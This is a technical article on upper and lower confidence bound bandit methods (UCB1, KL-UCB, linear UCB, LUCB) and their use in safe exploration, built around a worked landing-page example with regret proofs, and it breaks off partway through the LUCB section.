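# Upper and lower confidence bounds for choosing actions, and their use in safe exploration

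## The bandit problem, regret and what a safety requirement adds

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods are rules for choosing repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs. After each choice, a UCB method calculates an interval for every action that probably contains the action's true average payoff, then takes the action whose interval has the highest upper end. A related method, LUCB, uses both ends of these intervals to identify the best action. Researchers first developed these methods to earn as much as possible over a long run or to learn the right answer quickly. Since the mid-2010s, some have also used the intervals to limit the damage a learner does while it is still learning, which is one branch of safe exploration.

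All of this work starts from the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. The literature goes back to 1933, and medical trials were an early motivation. A doctor who gives each new patient one of several treatments wants to find the best one without giving too many patients a worse one. Most of the prominent modern uses are on the web, where a site has to pick an advertisement, headline or page layout for each visitor.

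### Arms, rounds and rewards

In the basic version of the problem, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls stochastic bandits, a learner chooses from a fixed set of actions, called arms, over a number of rounds. In each round it plays one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's own probability distribution, which never changes. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it played. For example, a website that shows a visitor one headline never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on another. By contrast, an investor who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did.

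The learner can find out about an arm only by playing it, and each play may earn less than the best arm would. Playing an arm to learn about it is exploration, and playing the arm that looks best so far is exploitation. The assumptions are strong, since real visitors change their habits. Slivkins also covers models in which rewards drift or an adversary picks them.

One small example will do for most purposes. A company has five versions of its landing page, and counts a click as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. It has used one version for years and trusts it. This default gets a click from half of all visitors. One of the four alternatives is better and three are worse:

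| Arm | Mean reward | Gap to the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Default page | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Better alternative | 0.6 | 0 |
| Each of three worse alternatives | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The means come from the simulations in *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), although the paper's theory allows for noisier rewards than clicks. The company may well know the default's mean from long use, but it does not know the other four means or which page has which.

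### Regret

The gap in the last column is the average reward that the company gives up each time it plays that arm instead of the best one. Adding up the gaps over all rounds gives the regret, the standard measure of how well a bandit method does:

$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{I_t} = \sum_{i} T_i(n)\,\Delta_i$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the mean of the best arm, $I_t$ is the arm played in round $t$, $T_i(n)$ is the number of times the learner has played arm $i$ in the first $n$ rounds, and $\Delta_i$ is that arm's gap. The second form follows from the first by grouping the rounds by arm. To prove that a method has small regret, it is therefore enough to prove that it rarely plays bad arms.

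Suppose the company splits its first 1,000 visitors evenly, 200 to a page. Its regret is 200 × 0.1 for the default plus 600 × 0.2 for the three worse pages, or 140 clicks. Had it shown everybody the default, the regret would have been 100. Regret therefore grows faster while the company explores this way than if it showed only the default. But if it then picks the right page and keeps it, its regret after 10,000 visitors is still 140, compared with 1,000 for showing only the default.

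This quantity is called the pseudo-regret, since it counts mean rewards and leaves out the luck of individual clicks. It still varies from one run to the next, because a learner's choices depend on the clicks it saw. Wu and colleagues prefer it because it captures this risk from exploring without being obscured by the noise in the rewards. Most theorems concern its average over runs, the expected regret, and how fast that grows with the number of rounds $n$. If it grows in proportion to $n$, the learner's average loss per round does not shrink. Good methods achieve growth like $\sqrt{n}$ or even $\log n$.

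### Confidence intervals

How many plays does it take to tell a good page from a bad one? The usual tool is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. If $\hat\mu$ is the average of $u$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ is the true mean, then

$$P\left(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2u\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an error probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the half-width of a confidence interval, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2u)}$. The ends of the interval are the lower and upper confidence bounds.

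Suppose 100 visitors see the default page and 50 of them click, and let $\delta$ be 0.05. Then $\ln 40$ is about 3.69, dividing by 200 gives 0.0184, and the square root is 0.136, so the interval runs from 0.364 to 0.636. It contains the means of all five pages, so 100 visitors are too few to show whether the default is better or worse than any other page. The intervals of the default and the better page stop overlapping only when each half-width falls below 0.05, half the gap between their means, which takes 738 plays of each page. Telling the better page from a page worse than the default takes only 185 plays of each, because that gap is twice as large and the number of plays is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. Arms nearly as good as the best one therefore take the longest to rule out, though each mistaken play of them adds little regret.

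These figures hold for one interval that the company checks once, after a number of plays it fixed beforehand. A bandit method looks at every arm's interval in every round, and the number of plays behind each interval itself depends on earlier rewards. Proofs handle this by making the intervals wide enough that, with high probability, all of them hold in every round. Slivkins uses a half-width of $\sqrt{2\ln T/N}$ for $N$ plays in a problem of $T$ rounds, which makes the chance of error at most $2/T^4$ for any one arm. With 10,000 rounds and 100 plays, the half-width is 0.43 instead of 0.136, which makes the interval nearly useless at that point.

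A simple bandit method shows why reliable confidence intervals are useful. It tries each arm $N$ times and then always plays the arm with the highest average. Suppose there are two arms and both intervals contain the true means, which Slivkins calls the clean event. If the learner picks the wrong arm, that arm's average must have been at least as high as the best arm's. Each average is within one half-width of its true mean, so the true means differ by at most two half-widths, which limits the regret in each later round. Total regret over $T$ rounds is then at most about $N$ from exploring plus $T$ times two half-widths from the rounds that follow. Balancing the two terms gives an $N$ of roughly $T^{2/3}$ and regret that grows at the same rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. UCB1, the standard version of UCB, improves on this by adjusting its exploration as rewards come in.

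The calculation ignores runs outside the clean event because they are so unlikely that even a total loss in them would hardly change the average. At a probability of $2/T^4$, they are no cause for concern. With a larger error probability, such as one run in a hundred, the average may still look fine, but the worst losses can occur in the runs where the intervals failed.

Hoeffding's inequality needs rewards with known limits. Much of the theory assumes instead that the noise is subgaussian, meaning that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution of a given spread. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) adopts the formal definition, in which noise $\eta$ with mean zero is $R$-subgaussian if the average of $e^{\lambda\eta}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2R^2/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. Rewards of 0 or 1 satisfy this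 with $R = 1/2$. The theory of Wu and colleagues allows $R = 1$, which doubles every half-width computed above and multiplies the required plays by four. If an algorithm assumes a smaller $R$ than the true one, its intervals will be too narrow and the guarantees that rest on them may fail.

### What "safe" can mean

Wu and colleagues open their paper with a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants to use a bandit algorithm on its landing page. Zonlex needs cash to run its operations, so it cannot lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. The manager knows that standard methods experiment "wildly" at first, but without experiments Zonlex will never find a better page.

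Companies usually run an A/B test on 10% of their traffic. Even if every test page earned nothing, revenue would fall by about 10% at most. But if each of four alternatives needs 738 test visitors, the site must receive nearly 30,000 visitors before Zonlex can distinguish the better page from the default, and the wait grows quickly as the gap between them shrinks. If Zonlex stops early, it may discard the better page.

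Zonlex wants its total reward to stay close to a baseline. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, with $\mu_i$ the mean of arm $i$, $\mu_0$ that of the default arm and $\alpha$ the fraction the company can afford to lose, the requirement is

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} T_i(t)\,\mu_i \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 \quad \text{after every round } t$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu_0 = 0.5$, Zonlex must average at least 0.45 a round from the first round onward. Each play of the default adds 0.05 to its margin above this requirement, each play of the better page adds 0.15, and each play of a worse page subtracts 0.05. A learner therefore breaks the requirement if it tries a worse page in the first round, but not if it plays the default once beforehand. An even split over the five pages averages 0.46 a round, which meets the requirement over a full cycle but can break it earlier if the worse pages come first.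 Conservative UCB, proposed by Wu and colleagues, relies on this kind of running total. The total uses mean rewards, however, so Zonlex can still earn less than the formula suggests after an unlucky run of visitors.

Others may care mainly about the early rounds, perhaps because the system will run only briefly or because a bad start would end the project. The natural policy then is the pessimistic one of playing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) considers a learner that starts with recorded data it did not choose, and treats this rule as suitable for short deployments. If the company has years of records on its default page and none on the others, the rule keeps showing the default. That loses 10 clicks in the first 100 rounds, against 14 for the even split, but the company doesn't discover the better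 page.

An operator who adjusts prices to steer demand on a power grid must keep the grid within its operating limits after every action. An average or a running total is not good enough, because a month within the limits does not make up for one overload. Amani and colleagues study limits of this kind and contrast them with constraints on cumulative reward, under which the permitted actions depend on the history. They also note that related work defines safety in many ways, such as never visiting fatal states.

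A limit on each action makes exploration very hard in the five-page example. Suppose no page may have a mean below 0.45. Three pages are then forbidden, but the company cannot learn which ones without showing them to somebody, so its only safe choice is the default. Amani and colleagues can make progress because, in their model, a single unknown vector governs both the losses and the safety of all actions. Playing actions already known to be safe therefore gives information about actions nobody has tried.

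The remaining worry is the rare disastrous run. Suppose two methods are each used for 10,000 rounds on the five pages. One has a regret of 20 in every run. The other has a regret of 10 in 99 runs out of 100, and of 1,000 in the last, because an unlucky start led it to stop showing the better page and show only the default from then on. Their averages are 20 and 19.9. A theorem about expected regret cannot distinguish them, but the difference may matter a great deal to a company that will run the method only once. The probability of such very large losses is called the regret tail. Wu and colleagues give guarantees on the average and guarantees that hold with a chosen probability. Only the second kind limits how often a bad run can happen, and it does not limit the loss in a run where the guarantee fails.

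Always playing the default does fairly well on all of these counts, provided the default itself respects the limits, but its regret grows by 0.1 every round. It is harder to stay safe and still find the better page.

### Two methods called LUCB

The abbreviation LUCB stands for two different things in this literature. Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, chose it for a method that uses both lower and upper confidence bounds to decide which arms to sample and when to stop. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a paper on choosing parameter settings for algorithms, spells the name out as "Lower Upper Confidence Bound". The method is for best-arm identification, which means naming the best arm after as few plays as possible, with at most a set probability of error. Rewards earned along the way do not count,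 so a play of a 0.4 page is treated the same as a play of the 0.6 page. The method therefore does not aim for small regret or protect Zonlex's revenue.

Amani and colleagues also use LUCB to mean linear UCB, a method that aims for small regret when each action has a list of numerical features and its expected loss is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. Their Safe-LUCB is a version of linear UCB that respects a limit in every round, and it is unrelated to best-arm identification. To avoid confusion, it is simplest to write "linear UCB" for the regret method and "LUCB" for the best-arm method, except in the name Safe-LUCB, where the letters still mean linear UCB.

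## How UCB chooses an action and why its average loss is small

A learner that tries every arm a fixed number of times wastes plays on arms that already look bad. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) derived the minimum number of such plays a learner needs in the long run, and used upper confidence bounds to build a rule that achieves this minimum.

Their rule already contains the main idea of UCB, although it does not always play the arm with the highest bound. The leader is the arm with the highest average among those that have had at least a set share of the plays. The learner considers the arms in turn, playing each one if its upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's average and otherwise playing the leader. An arm with a low average therefore keeps getting plays as long as it might still be better than the leader.

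These bounds were generally hard to compute, because each one depended on the whole sequence of rewards from an arm. Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proposed a simpler class of rules that also did well in simulations over moderate numbers of rounds. Agrawal (1995) introduced bounds that were a simple function of an arm's total reward. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted Agrawal's rule into UCB1. Their guarantee holds after any number of rounds and for any rewards between 0 and 1, whereas the earlier guarantees applied only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

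### The UCB1 index

UCB1 plays every arm once. After that it always plays the arm with the highest index:

$$\text{index}_i = \hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward from arm $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has played it, and $t$ is the total number of plays across all arms. The second term is the exploration bonus. It has the same form as the half-width $\sqrt{2\ln T/N}$ from the introduction, but with $t$ in place of the total number of rounds $T$, so the company need not know in advance how many visitors it will get. As Slivkins points out, an arm can have a high index because its average reward is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are good reasons to play it.

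In the example of the five landing pages, every page has a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln 5}$, or 1.79, after one visitor each. If only one of the five visitors clicked, the page that visitor saw has an index of 2.79 and the others have 1.79, so UCB shows it to the sixth visitor. If the sixth visitor does not click, the page's average drops to 0.5 and its bonus to 1.34, for an index of 1.84. The bonus of the other four pages has risen to 1.89, because $t$ has grown while their counts have stayed at one. UCB therefore shows the seventh visitor a page that has never had a click.

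By round 50, if each page has had ten visitors, the bonus is about 0.88. This is far more than the gaps of 0.1 and 0.2. Even if every average happened to equal the true mean, the indices would be 1.48 for the better page, 1.38 for the default and 1.28 for the others. The better page would get the next three visitors, and then its index would fall below that of the default. In practice, the averages are also unreliable at this stage, since an average over ten visitors is typically off by about 0.16. (An index above 1 is impossible as a click rate, but the algorithm only uses the ranking.)

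What happens later is easiest to see if we ignore luck and let each average stay at its true mean. UCB1 always plays the arm with the highest index, and playing it lowers that index, so the five indices stay close together. Solving for the play counts that make them equal gives roughly the following:

| Visitors so far | Better page | Default | Each worse page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 22 | 16 |
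| 1,000 | 497 | 194 | 103 |
| 10,000 | 8,250 | 850 | 300 |

As the number of visitors grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the share sent to the better page rises from half to more than four fifths. A worse page still gets new visitors, but only about 200 of the extra 9,000. Results from real runs vary around these figures.

### Why the learner has to be optimistic

UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward because always playing the arm with the highest average can mean missing the best arm. If the best arm's first few rewards happen to be low, it may never be played again, and its average will stay too low because an arm's average changes only when the arm is played.

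Suppose the company has only the better page and the default, with means of 0.6 and 0.5, and a greedy learner starts by showing each to one visitor. The better page gets no click with probability 0.4, and the default gets one with probability 0.5, so both happen in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of all runs. The better page then has an average of 0, while the default's one click keeps its average above 0 however many later visitors ignore it. The learner therefore never shows the better page again and loses an average of 0.1 clicks per visitor. After 10,000 visitors, these runs have a regret of about 1,000, which alone adds about 200 to the average regret over all runs.

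A little randomness does not necessarily solve this. Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Reward Out*, studied a learner that redraws a random sample from each arm's past rewards in every round, with replacement, and plays the arm whose sample has the highest average. If the best arm's only reward so far is 0, every sample from it consists of a 0, and the learner may never return to it. For two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, they proved that the expected regret is at least

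$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mu_1)\,\Delta\,(n-1)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the mean of the better arm and $\Delta$ is the gap. For the two pages, that comes to 0.02 clicks per visitor. Trying each arm $k$ times at the start replaces $1-\mu_1$ with $(1-\mu_1)^k$. With ten tries the factor is only about 0.0001, but the regret still grows in proportion to $n$.

Another common remedy is to play a random arm with some small probability. If this probability stays constant, the learner keeps wasting the same fraction of its plays on bad arms. Auer and colleagues proved that the regret grows only logarithmically if the probability shrinks like $1/n$, but in their version the learner must start with a positive lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best arms, which a company is unlikely to know if it does not know its click rates.

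UCB1 recovers from the unlucky start without any such knowledge. Suppose the better page gets no click from its first visitor, and every visitor to the default page clicks. After six visitors, five of them to the default, the default's index is 1 + 0.85 = 1.85. The better page's index is 0 + 1.89 = 1.89, so the seventh visitor sees the better page. UCB1 never permanently stops trying an arm, because the bonus of an arm that isn't chosen keeps rising with $\ln t$.

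If the learner overestimates an arm, it plays the arm and soon collects rewards that correct the estimate, whereas an underestimate persists because the learner stops playing that arm. Adding the bonus makes nearly all mistakes overestimates. The pessimistic rule from the introduction makes them underestimates, so it can get stuck on the default page.

### Why UCB1 rarely plays a bad arm

The proof starts from the clean event, in which every arm's average is within one bonus of its true mean. Write $c_i$ for the bonus of a bad arm $i$, and mark the best arm with a star. If UCB1 plays arm $i$, then

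$$\mu_i + 2c_i \;\ge\; \hat\mu_i + c_i \;\ge\; \hat\mu_* + c_* \;\ge\; \mu^*$$

The first inequality holds because the bad arm's average is at most one bonus above its mean. The middle one is just the rule for choosing an arm. The last holds because the best arm's average is at most one bonus below its mean. Comparing the two ends, the gap $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ can be at most $2c_i$. UCB1 therefore plays a bad arm only while its interval is wide enough to reach the best mean. Putting in the formula for the bonus gives

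$$\Delta_i \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_i \le \frac{8\ln t}{\Delta_i^2}$$

Once the bad arm has had more plays than this, UCB1 leaves it alone until $\ln t$ has grown enough to allow another.

Once a bad arm has been played $8\ln n/\Delta_i^2$ times, UCB1 can play it again only if an interval fails, meaning that the bad arm's average is at least one bonus too high or the best arm's average is at least one bonus too low. For any given number of plays, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each error by $e^{-4\ln t} = t^{-4}$.

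Since the number of plays is itself random, Auer and colleagues add up the probabilities for every possible pair of play counts. There are fewer than $t^2$ pairs in round $t$, so the total for that round is at most $2t^2/t^4 = 2/t^2$. Adding this over all rounds, even infinitely many, gives $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3. On average, then, failed intervals cause only three or four extra plays of each bad arm over the whole life of the algorithm. The expected number of plays of arm $i$ satisfies

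$$\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)] \le \frac{8\ln n}{\Delta_i^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

where the 1 comes from rounding up. Since regret is the sum of plays times gaps, multiplying by $\Delta_i$ and adding over the arms gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le 8\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i$$

For the five pages, the bound is $200\ln n + 3$. The default contributes $80\ln n$ and each of the three worse pages $40\ln n$. The default contributes the most even though it is closest to the best page, because UCB1 may need many more visitors to rule it out. At 10,000 visitors the bound is still larger than the loss from showing only the default.

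The theorem holds under weaker assumptions than those of the basic bandit model. Auer and colleagues note that the rewards of different arms may depend on each other, and that an arm's successive rewards need not be independent or follow the same distribution. The theorem only requires that the expected value of an arm's next reward is still $\mu_i$, whatever its earlier rewards were. A click rate that drifts over the year breaks this condition.

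### When the gaps are very small

The bound contains $1/\Delta_i$, which grows without limit as the gap $\Delta_i$ shrinks toward zero. With a gap of 0.001 and 10,000 rounds, one arm's term is about 74,000. But even playing that arm in every round would lose only 10 clicks on average. The bound is far too loose in this case, but it is easy to improve.

Slivkins does so by choosing a threshold $\varepsilon$. All arms with gaps of at most $\varepsilon$ together cost no more than $\varepsilon n$, because each play of one of them loses at most $\varepsilon$. Each of the remaining arms costs at most about $8\ln n/\varepsilon$ by the theorem. For $K$ arms the total is therefore at most

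$$\varepsilon n + \frac{8K\ln n}{\varepsilon}$$

apart from a small constant term for each arm. The two terms are equal when $\varepsilon = \sqrt{8K\ln n/n}$, and the regret is then about $5.7\sqrt{Kn\ln n}$ at most, whatever the gaps are.

This is consistent with the logarithmic bound, which applies when the gaps stay fixed as $n$ grows. The square-root bound covers the worst-case gaps for each $n$, and those gaps get smaller as $n$ increases. A company with a particular set of pages will eventually see logarithmic growth, but it can't tell how long that will take if it doesn't know the gaps.

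Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same rate for a version of UCB that assumes normally distributed noise and a known number of rounds. They note that no method can improve on $\sqrt{Kn}$ in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors, and that Audibert and Bubeck removed the remaining logarithm in 2009 with a refined method. In either form, the average loss per round tends to zero, and for UCB1 it falls at least as fast as $\sqrt{K\ln n/n}$.

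### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Lai and Robbins proved that any rule that works on every problem must keep playing the bad arms, so its regret keeps growing.

Lai and Robbins consider only learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$ on every problem in the class. This excludes rules such as always showing the default page, which has no regret if the default is best but regret proportional to $n$ otherwise. The property is now usually called consistency, though Lai and Robbins used that word for a weaker one. UCB1 is consistent in the modern sense because its regret is logarithmic.

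Their bound measures how hard it is to tell two reward distributions apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For rewards of 0 or 1 with means $p$ and $q$, it is

$$d(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the average amount of evidence that one reward supplies against the mean $q$ when the true mean is $p$, where evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the rewards all follow distributions of this kind, then every consistent rule satisfies

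$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]}{\ln n} \ge \frac{1}{d(\mu_i,\mu^*)}$$

for each bad arm $i$. Lai and Robbins prove the result for other families with one unknown parameter too, such as normal rewards with a known variance.

The proof compares two cases. In the real case, the default has a mean of 0.5 and the best page has a mean of 0.6. The imaginary case is the same except that the default has a mean slightly above 0.6. The learner can tell the cases apart only from visitors who are shown the default. In the imaginary case, a consistent learner must show the default to almost every visitor, so it must be very unlikely to show it only about $\ln n$ times. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, implies that the probability of this is less than $n^{a-1}$ for a small $a$.

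Suppose the learner shows the default fewer than $(1-\delta)\ln n/d$ times, where $d$ is the divergence between its two possible distributions and $\delta$ is small but larger than $a$. With so few rewards, the likelihood ratio between the worlds is almost certainly below $n^{1-a}$, so this outcome can be at most $n^{1-a}$ times as likely in the real world as in the imaginary one. Multiplying this factor by the outcome's probability in the imaginary world shows that its probability in the real world tends to zero. The learner must therefore almost always show the default at least $(1-\delta)\ln n/d$ times, even in the real world, where it is the wrong page.

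For the default page, $d(0.5, 0.6)$ is 0.0204, so a consistent rule must eventually show that page about $49\ln n$ times. It must show each worse page about $12.3\ln n$ times. Multiplying each count by that page's gap and adding the results gives a minimum regret of roughly $12.3\ln n$ for all five pages. The upper bound in UCB1's theorem is $200\ln n$, about 16 times as much.

Part of this difference comes from the algorithm and part from the proof. For gaps near the middle of the range, $d$ is close to its smallest possible value, $2\Delta^2$. An interval that used this minimum would have a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln t/(2n_i)}$, and UCB1's bonus is twice that. Since the number of plays depends on the square of the width, the larger bonus increases the number of plays by a factor of four. The other factor of four comes from the proof, which allows a bad arm's average to be a full bonus above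 its mean. After many plays the average is usually close to the mean, so UCB1 tends to leave the arm once one bonus, rather than two, is smaller than the gap.

Auer and colleagues knew about the slack and also proposed UCB2, which commits to an arm for increasingly long stretches. The constant in its bound can be made arbitrarily close to $1/(2\Delta_i^2)$ plays per unit of $\ln n$, the best possible for a bound that depends only on the gaps.

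### How KL-UCB attains the bound

The amount of exploration needed can depend on the spread of the rewards as well as the gaps. Suppose two advertisements have click rates of 1% and 2%. The quantity $1/(2\Delta^2)$ is 5,000, but $1/d(0.01, 0.02)$ is only about 321. Rewards that are nearly always 0 have a much smaller spread than fair coin flips, so the learner needs far fewer of them to detect the difference. UCB1 uses the same bonus for both kinds of reward, so it explores the worse advertisement much longer than it has to.

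Auer and colleagues tried to fix this with a bonus that depends on each arm's observed variance. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. A method called KL-UCB, which Garivier and Cappé and also Maillard, Munos and Stoltz analysed in 2011, puts the divergence directly into the index:

$$\text{index}_i = \max\left\{q : n_i\, d(\hat\mu_i, q) \le \ln t + c\ln\ln t\right\}$$

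where $c$ is a small constant that matters mainly for the proof. In words, the index is the highest mean that the observed rewards do not yet make too implausible. The algorithm finds it with a short numerical search, since for most values there is no simple formula. After ten visitors and five clicks at round 50, and with $c = 0$, the index is 0.87. UCB1's index for the same record is 1.38. A KL-UCB index can never exceed 1.

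The reason it attains the Lai–Robbins bound is short. After enough plays, a bad arm's average is close to $\mu_i$. Its index can then reach the best mean only while $n_i\,d(\mu_i,\mu^*)$ is at most about $\ln t$, in other words while

$$n_i \lesssim \frac{\ln t}{d(\mu_i,\mu^*)}$$

This is the minimum number of plays that any consistent rule must make. The full proof must also show that the cases where the bounds fail add only terms that grow more slowly than $\ln n$. For rewards of 0 or 1, no consistent rule has smaller regret than KL-UCB in the limit. Lai and Robbins also used likelihood ratios to build their 1985 bounds for such rewards, but KL-UCB has an index that is easier to use and guarantees for finite $n$.

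The limit applies to average regret. KL-UCB can have very low average regret and still have very high regret in rare runs, because its narrower interval leaves less margin for unlucky samples.

### Linear UCB

All of these methods learn about each arm separately. Suppose the company builds its pages from ten headlines, ten pictures and ten buttons, which makes 1,000 possible pages. UCB1 would have to show every page before it could start comparing them. But if each part adds a fixed amount to the click rate, there are only 30 unknown numbers, and each visitor gives information about hundreds of pages.

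This is a linear bandit, the setting of linear UCB. Each action has a feature vector $x$ with $d$ entries, and its mean reward is $x^\top\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is the vector of unknown weights. From here on, $d$ is the number of features, not the divergence. For the pages, $x$ has 30 entries, with a 1 for each part the page uses and a 0 for the rest. UCB methods for this problem first estimate the weights, then use the estimates to work out how high each action's mean reward could be.

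The estimate comes from regularised least squares. If the learner has taken actions $x_1,\ldots,x_t$ and received rewards $y_1,\ldots,y_t$, it calculates

$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t}x_sx_s^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_sy_s$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. The term $\lambda I$ makes it possible to invert the matrix before the learner has tried actions in every direction. The matrix $V_t$ acts as a count of plays, but it counts by direction in the space of features and not by action.

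In place of an interval for each arm there is now one region for all the weights together. It is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate:

$$C_t = \left\{\theta : \sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta_t)^\top V_t(\theta-\hat\theta_t)} \le \beta_t\right\}$$

$$\beta_t = R\sqrt{d\ln\frac{1+tL^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S$$

The radius $\beta_t$ has two parts. The first allows for $R$-subgaussian noise in the rewards. It increases with the number of features and depends on $L$, an upper limit on the length of any feature vector. The second allows for the bias from $\lambda$, which pulls the estimate towards zero, and requires an upper limit $S$ on the length of $\theta^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the ellipsoid contains the true weights in every round. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published this form of the ellipsoid in 2011, and Amani and colleagues use it in Safe-LUCB.

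The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has explored and long in the others. Take two features and $\lambda = 1$, and suppose the learner has played the action $(1,0)$ 100 times and $(0,1)$ 100 times. Then both diagonal entries of $V_t$ are 101, and the reward estimate for $(0.6, 0.8)$, which the learner has never tried, is as certain as the estimates for the two actions it has tried. If all 200 plays had gone to $(1,0)$, the estimate for $(0.6, 0.8)$ would be about eight times as uncertain as it is after the even split, because its reward depends more on the second weight, and plays of $(1,0)$ give no information about that weight.

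Linear UCB then chooses the action and the weights together:

$$(x_{t+1},\tilde\theta_{t+1}) = \underset{x,\;\theta\in C_t}{\arg\max}\; x^\top\theta$$

It imagines the most favourable weights in the ellipsoid and takes the action that would be best if they were true. For any one action, the most favourable weights can be worked out exactly, and the maximum is

$$x^\top\hat\theta_t + \beta_t\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$$

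This is again an estimate plus a bonus. With 100 plays in each of two directions, $R = 1/2$, $L = S = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is about 3.0 and the bonus for $(0.6, 0.8)$ is about 0.30. If every arm has its own feature, so that no arm gives information about another, the square root becomes $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n_i}$, and the bonus shrinks with the number of plays almost as it does in UCB1.

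The regret proof is also much the same. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the optimistic value of the chosen action is at least the true value of the best one. The loss in a round is therefore no larger than the error in that optimistic value, which is at most $2\beta_t\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$. A large error means the action points in a poorly explored direction, and playing it increases $V_t$ in that direction. Since there are only $d$ independent directions, large errors cannot happen often. Adding up the losses over all rounds gives regret of order $d\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithms, even if there are infinitely many actions.

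The saving depends on the linear model. If a headline works well with one picture and badly with another, no set of 30 weights describes the click rates. The ellipsoid may then exclude the weights that best describe them, while the bonus keeps shrinking. The company could add a feature for each combination of headline and picture, but this would increase $d$. Kveton and colleagues reported in 2019 that when rewards are a nonlinear function of the features, researchers could construct only approximate confidence sets, which tended to be wider than necessary.

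## How LUCB finds the best action

UCB keeps its regret low by giving most of its plays to the arm that looks best. This makes it slow to prove which arm is best, because that also takes plenty of data on the runner-up. In the example of the five landing pages, UCB1 shows the default to only about 850 of the first 10,000 visitors, and the default's upper bound is then still above the better page's true mean.

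A company that wants to pick a page and end the test can use LUCB instead. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues designed it for the slightly more general task of finding the $m$ arms with the highest means. Their slides give the examples of choosing advertisements for a web page, picking the best manufactured products from quality tests, and selecting the fittest candidates in an optimisation algorithm. The user sets an error probability $\delta$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm that the method returns must have a mean no more than $\varepsilon$ below the $m$-th highest mean.

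Two of LUCB's designers had already published a method called Halving, which plays all the remaining arms equally often, discards the half with the lower average rewards, and repeats. Halving needs the same number of plays whether the best arms are far ahead or barely ahead. They had also published Adapt, but it turned out to lack the guarantee they had claimed, and they designed LUCB to replace it.

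### The leader and the challenger

LUCB first plays every arm once. After that it works in rounds of two plays. At the start of each round it puts the $m$ arms with the highest averages in a top group. The leader is the arm in the top group with the lowest lower bound, and the challenger is the arm outside it with the highest upper bound. These two arms are the likeliest to be in the wrong group. Writing $h$ for the leader, $l$ for the challenger and $\beta$ for the half-width of an arm's interval, LUCB stops and names the top group if

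$$(\hat\mu_l+\beta_l)-(\hat\mu_h-\beta_h)<\varepsilon$$

Otherwise it plays the leader and the challenger once each and checks again. The standard version, LUCB1, uses the half-width

$$\beta(u,t)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2u}\ln\frac{5nt^4}{4\delta}}$$

for an arm with $u$ plays in round $t$ of a problem with $n$ arms. *Information maximization for a broad variety of multi-armed bandit games* (2025) still uses this version as a baseline for finding several best arms.

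When $m$ is 1, the top group contains a single arm, so the leader is simply the arm with the highest average. Suppose the company wants one page, with zero tolerance, and has these invented intervals partway through the search:

| Page | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Default | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
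| D | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

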